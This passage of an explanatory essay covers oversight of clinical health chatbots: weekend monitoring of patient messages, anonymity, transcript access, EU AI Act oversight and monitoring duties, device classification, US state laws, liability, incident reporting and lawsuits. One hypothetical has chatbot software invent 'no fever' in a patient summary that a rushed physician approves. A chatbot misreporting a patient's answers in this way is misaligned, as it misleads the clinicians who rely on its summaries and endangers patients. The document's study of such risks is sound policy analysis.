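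English and American law usually doesn't require a bystander to rescue a stranger, but a clinic owes its own patients reasonable care. Someone who takes on a task that others rely on may also have to do it carefully. It is unclear how a court would apply these principles to a chatbot transcript that nobody has read. Reasonable care probably includes deciding in advance who reads urgent answers at weekends, though it can't require a perfect response to every message.

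The clinic also chose when to send Daniel its questions. If it can't staff the weekend, it could send them on Tuesday mornings. He could still write on a Friday, but the clinic would no longer prompt him to disclose something just after its staff had gone home.

### What the screen promises

Daniel's expectations depend on what the clinic told him. A patient who assumes a clinician is reading, as one MindfulDiary user did, may wait for a reply instead of phoning someone else.

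| Words on the screen | What Daniel may conclude | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Your care team reviews your answers." | Someone will read this tonight | Nobody reads it until Monday |
| "This chat is not monitored." | Nobody will ever read it | He may be shocked when a nurse phones, or leave out something she needs to know |
| "Nurses read answers from 8:00 to 18:00, Monday to Friday. Nobody will see this message before Monday." | He has to contact someone else tonight | He may be too unwell to do it |

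The third wording is the best because it is true and specific. It should appear when Daniel mentions the tablets, since he is unlikely to remember a notice he accepted in March. It corrects a false belief, but it doesn't replace a nurse on duty, because Daniel still has to make the call himself.

A frightened person could easily read the word "monitoring" in a data-use statement as a promise that someone will watch over them. Lange and colleagues report that the operators of jAImes, the German Parkinson's chatbot, had users confirm a statement that covered storing conversations for monitoring and improvement. In that statement, "monitoring" meant monitoring the software, and no clinician followed the conversations as they happened.

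### Anonymity against rescue

A clinic can phone Daniel because it knows who he is. The jAImes team couldn't phone the person who wrote about suicidal thoughts because the service was anonymous. They still kept it anonymous, partly so that people would feel able to disclose stigmatised concerns. Lange and colleagues also argue that a service should collect no more personal data than it needs, and they accept that anonymity rules out contacting anyone individually.

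There is a good argument for their choice not to collect names. Names alone would have saved nobody, because no staff were monitoring the conversations and the service had no way to respond to an emergency. The service would also have held a list of people with Parkinson's disease and their most private worries, which someone could leak. Some users would have stayed silent as a result, and so would not have seen even a crisis number.

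But a disclosure is worth much less if nobody can act on it. The study didn't compare the chatbot with a service that asks for names, so we don't know how many people anonymity encouraged to speak. Anonymity also limits what the team can learn. Nobody can find out whether the person who wrote about suicide got help or is still alive. The team also can't properly check whether the chatbot fails some groups more than others, because race and ethnicity weren't recorded and users gave their age group in only 11.3% of conversations.

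A service could stay anonymous by default but, when someone mentions suicide, ask whether they would like a person to call and let them leave a number. The service would need staff to make the calls, and the people in most danger may refuse. But it would help some people whom jAImes can't reach, without asking everyone else for a name. For a charity that already has a telephone helpline, this seems clearly better than either keeping everyone anonymous or identifying every user.

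### Who may read a transcript

In a clinic the patient isn't anonymous, so privacy depends on who can open the transcript and why. Different readers need different things:

| Reader | Purpose | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse on duty | Reach a patient in danger | Transcript, name, phone number, location |
| Treating clinician | Care for the patient | Transcript and medical record |
| Quality reviewer | Measure how often the chatbot fails | Transcript and relevant parts of the record, with a code instead of a name |
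| Developer | Correct a fault | The failed exchange and the software's log, usually without the patient's identity |

Grow Therapy limits access to designated quality staff and the client's own therapist, according to Scult and colleagues. The jAImes operators stored no direct identifiers, kept the data on servers in the EU and configured their outside AI suppliers' services to retain nothing. What suppliers retain matters because a patient's words can pass through several companies before any clinician sees them.

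A hospital doesn't always need consent to read a chatbot transcript. EU data protection law lets it use health data to provide care, and the US privacy rule for health services (HIPAA) allows its use for treatment and quality checks. HIPAA doesn't cover most consumer chatbots, where the company's own terms matter more. Even where the law doesn't require consent, patients should know that staff may read what they write, because a man who tells the chatbot about his drinking may assume that only his doctor will see it.

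Using transcripts for research or to improve a product is harder to justify as part of care, so a clinic should normally ask patients for separate consent. But the patients who refuse may be the ones with the most to hide, and a failure rate calculated from the remaining transcripts could then be too low. The clinic therefore shouldn't make its basic safety review depend on the same tick-box as product research.

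Removing names protects patients, but removing every identifying detail can make a transcript useless. Suppose a program deletes all dates and treatments from Ana's conversation. The reviewer reads that a woman felt shivery and took paracetamol, and marks the conversation harmless without knowing that Ana had chemotherapy nine days earlier. The program could keep the interval and delete the calendar date, but patients also mention other identifying details, such as their street, their employer and their daughter's school.

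Lange and colleagues chose not to publish the jAImes logs because they couldn't fully de-identify the free text without losing its clinical meaning. This is reasonable, but outside experts can't easily check the LLM judge's ratings as a result. For its own reviewers, a clinic can replace each patient's name with a code that the nurse on duty can look up. A reviewer who finds Daniel's message can then raise the alarm without seeing his name.

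### Human oversight and monitoring in EU law

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on oversight, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, and most of these rules don't apply yet. The Act calls a developer a "provider" and an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, a "deployer".

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* sets out what a developer has to build. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. That last requirement is weak, because the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still followed ChatGPT's mistakes.

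The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in use. If staff have reason to think that normal use endangers people, the hospital must suspend the system and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would cover the 129 days of the jAImes study but might be too short for harm that builds up over a year.

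*Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (Springlex, 2024) requires developers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. A developer that tests a chatbot before launch and then waits for complaints wouldn't meet this standard. The article doesn't specify how many transcripts clinicians should read.

The duties on oversight and use were due to start in August 2026 for many systems. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The monitoring article wasn't in the postponed chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems,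 and the rules defining those systems were postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

These rules do not apply to systems already in use before the new dates unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A chatbot that a private clinic launches in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. It is unclear whether replacing the LLM would count as a significant change.

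The duty for chatbots to disclose that they are AI did start on time, on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains. Daniel can learn from this disclosure that he isn't writing to a nurse, but not whether a nurse will read his messages.

The same July regulation allows developers and hospitals, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data to find and correct bias. They can do so only if other data, such as anonymised records, won't work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This gives a clinic a lawful way to check whether its monitor misses more danger in one ethnic group than another, but doesn't require anyone to do so.

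### Which chatbots count as high-risk

The Act's list includes emergency patient triage. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service, even if it makes no diagnosis. They also include a chatbot that triggers emergency services in medical institutions.

*EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that if one module of a larger system has a high-risk use, the whole system counts as high-risk. Adding a clinician to check the output doesn't change this, because human oversight is itself a duty for high-risk systems. Tools that only manage appointments fall outside the triage rule.

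Ruth's follow-up chatbot, which sorted alerts by urgency and summoned an on-call doctor, might therefore be high-risk as a whole. An outside legal assessment classified jAImes, which only directs people to emergency services, as not high-risk. The rules could discourage a developer from adding the feature that would have saved Ruth. This isn't a strong argument against the extra duties, since a careful hospital would want to do most of what they require anyway. But a small company may decide that showing a phone number is cheaper. The guidelines aren't binding and were still a draft in June 2026, so the Commission could make this boundary clearer.

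### When a chatbot is a medical device

A chatbot can also fall under the older rules on medical devices. The EU and the US both look first at its intended purpose (what its maker intends it to do) rather than how the software works.

The assessment of jAImes concluded that the chatbot wasn't a medical device in the EU because it offers general information about a disease. Its crisis procedure didn't change that, since the procedure doesn't follow individual patients or manage their care. Lange and colleagues add that jAImes would need to be reassessed if it began to track symptoms or give individual advice. Ana's chatbot tracks her symptoms every evening, so its maker would find it much harder to argue that it is an information service.

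A disclaimer alone may not exclude a use from a chatbot's intended purpose under the AI Act. According to Osborne Clarke, the draft guidelines say a foreseeable use can count as part of that purpose unless the maker clearly excludes it in all its materials, including advertising. A chatbot covered by both the AI Act and the medical device rules must comply with both. Which chatbots are covered may change again, because the Commission published a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) to simplify the device rules and change how the AI Act refers to them.

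In the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, among other purposes. Congress exempted some software that supports health professionals, if they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients doesn't qualify. A chatbot that only records Ana's answers for her nurse therefore has a better case for staying outside device regulation than one that tells Ana what is wrong.

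### Clinical safety standards in England

The NHS in England has two standards for health software that fit the Friday case more closely than device law. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. Each party must keep a hazard log, explain in a safety case why the remaining risk is acceptable, and appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician with suitable training.

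The hazard "a suicidal message arrives after closing time" would belong in the clinic's log, with a named control such as an on-call nurse. The manufacturer couldn't manage this hazard alone because it doesn't set the clinic's hours. Neither standard guarantees that anyone will identify the hazard, but both make it harder to deny responsibility for it later.

### US state laws on mental health chatbots

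Several American states have passed laws on AI in mental health care, which Scult and colleagues describe as a patchwork. The table describes the laws of four states, as they were enacted, to show how much they differ. All date from 2025 except California's rule for clinics, which dates from 2024.

| State | Clinician review | Crisis response |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | AI may not conduct therapy, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment recommendation it drafts | No specific procedure |
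| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI that provides mental health care. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and must check its output | No specific procedure |
| Utah | No approval of each reply | A company gains a legal defence if it has a written safety policy, including procedures for responding to a risk of harm |
| California | Clinics must label AI messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them | Operators of companion chatbots must have a suicide protocol that refers users to crisis services |

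None of these laws requires anyone to phone Daniel. California's suicide rule requires only that chatbots direct people to help, and a clinic's symptom chatbot may not count as a companion chatbot. Illinois's law focuses on what AI tells patients, so a psychologist could approve every recommendation as the law requires without reading what a patient wrote on Friday.

The stricter laws prevent some harm, because a chatbot that is not allowed to act as a therapist has fewer chances to give bad therapy. But they may also push people towards general-purpose chatbots, where no clinician is involved. None of this shows which approach leads to fewer deaths.

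### Dividing responsibility

If Daniel takes the tablets on Saturday, his family will want to know who is to blame. It would be a mistake to blame one person before finding out which step failed.

| What went wrong | Who had most control over it |
|---|---|
| The monitor didn't recognise "there are enough" | The developer, and the clinic if it had raised the threshold |
| The flag went to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends | The clinic |
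| The screen promised that staff would read the message | Whoever wrote the words and whoever approved them |
| An on-call nurse saw the alert and closed it without phoning | The nurse, unless she had more alerts than one person could handle |

Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation may take on the developer's duties under the AI Act if it changes an AI tool's purpose. This could apply to a hospital that bought a general information chatbot and used it to follow patients after surgery.

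The hospital and the software developer can both contribute to an error that a clinician approves, although the clinician is the easiest to blame because her name is on the file. Suppose a hospital gives a physician 120 chatbot files to approve in a four-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. The summary in Ana's file includes "no fever", an answer the developer's software invented, and the physician approves it. She could have found the error in the transcript, but she didn't have time to read all 120 transcripts.

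Sign-off protects patients only if the physician is responsible for the advice she approves. She should answer for what she had the time, information and power to change. This is close to Article 26, which requires competence, authority and support. If she refuses to approve more than 40 files and the hospital overrules her, the hospital should answer for what she misses in the additional files.

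Therapists need the power to act as much as they need time. Grow's therapists can switch the coach off, even for all their clients at once, which gives them real control. But Scult and colleagues say the crisis notice appears in the therapist's portal, and more than half of the company's 25,000-plus therapists have at least one client who uses the coach. Many of these therapists will be asleep or on holiday when a notice arrives. The company has to say whether a therapist is on duty then and, if not, who is.

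*How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a draft Utah bill, dated 24 November 2026, that would establish when developers, doctors and healthcare organisations can be legally responsible for AI errors that harm patients. The bill would also require that patients be told when certain AI systems are in use.

### Incident reports and lawsuits

Chatbot companies still had no legal duty to report harm to patients in April 2026, when Reiter looked for evidence. A chatbot that qualifies as a medical device would be subject to medical device rules, but most chatbots that people ask about their health are general-purpose.

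Voluntary collections fill part of the gap. The Human Line Project publishes people's own stories, and the AI Incident Database is much larger but less carefully edited. Case reports that doctors publish in journals are probably more accurate. Companies see far more, but they treat their usage data as commercially sensitive. Health services may hesitate to publish cases that could get them sued. Reiter would like governments to require companies to report cases and to make it easy for users to submit their own.

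According to the law firm CMS, the AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they occur. These include incidents that lead to death or serious damage to health, according to the Act's explanation in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. If Daniel's sister happened to visit on Saturday and took the tablets away, the clinic might have nothing to report, even though its procedure had failed completely. For others to learn from such near misses, clinics would have to collect and share them themselves.

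Until reporting improves, lawsuits are one of the few ways details become public. They give one side's account, and courts have yet to decide whether the claims below are true. In July 2026 a former pastor in Florida, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, the condition Ruth had. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he argues that the chatbot was practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

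In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A third suit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

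These cases test whether a company can rely on a product's stated purpose when people predictably use it for something else. They are an imperfect guide to Daniel's case because no clinic had invited these people to report their symptoms. A clinic could hardly argue that its chatbot wasn't meant for patients. The dispute would be about what the clinic did with Daniel's answer, and the transcript would show the minute he gave it.
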